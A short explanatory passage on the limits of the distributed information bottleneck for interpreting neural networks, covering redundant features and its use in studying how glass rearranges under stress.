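Measuring how many bits a network keeps from each feature does not solve the problem of redundant features. If two columns of a table are identical, encoding the second uses more bits without adding information, so the network can drop either one. A researcher who sees zero bits for the dropped column could wrongly conclude that it is unrelated to the label.

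The distributed bottleneck is also part of the training, so it cannot explain a network that a bank already uses. This is less of a drawback for a scientist who wants to learn about the world rather than about a particular network. Murphy and Bassett used the method to find which parts of a glass's structure help predict where it will rearrange under stress. They found that how widely the useful information was spread depended on how the glass had been prepared.
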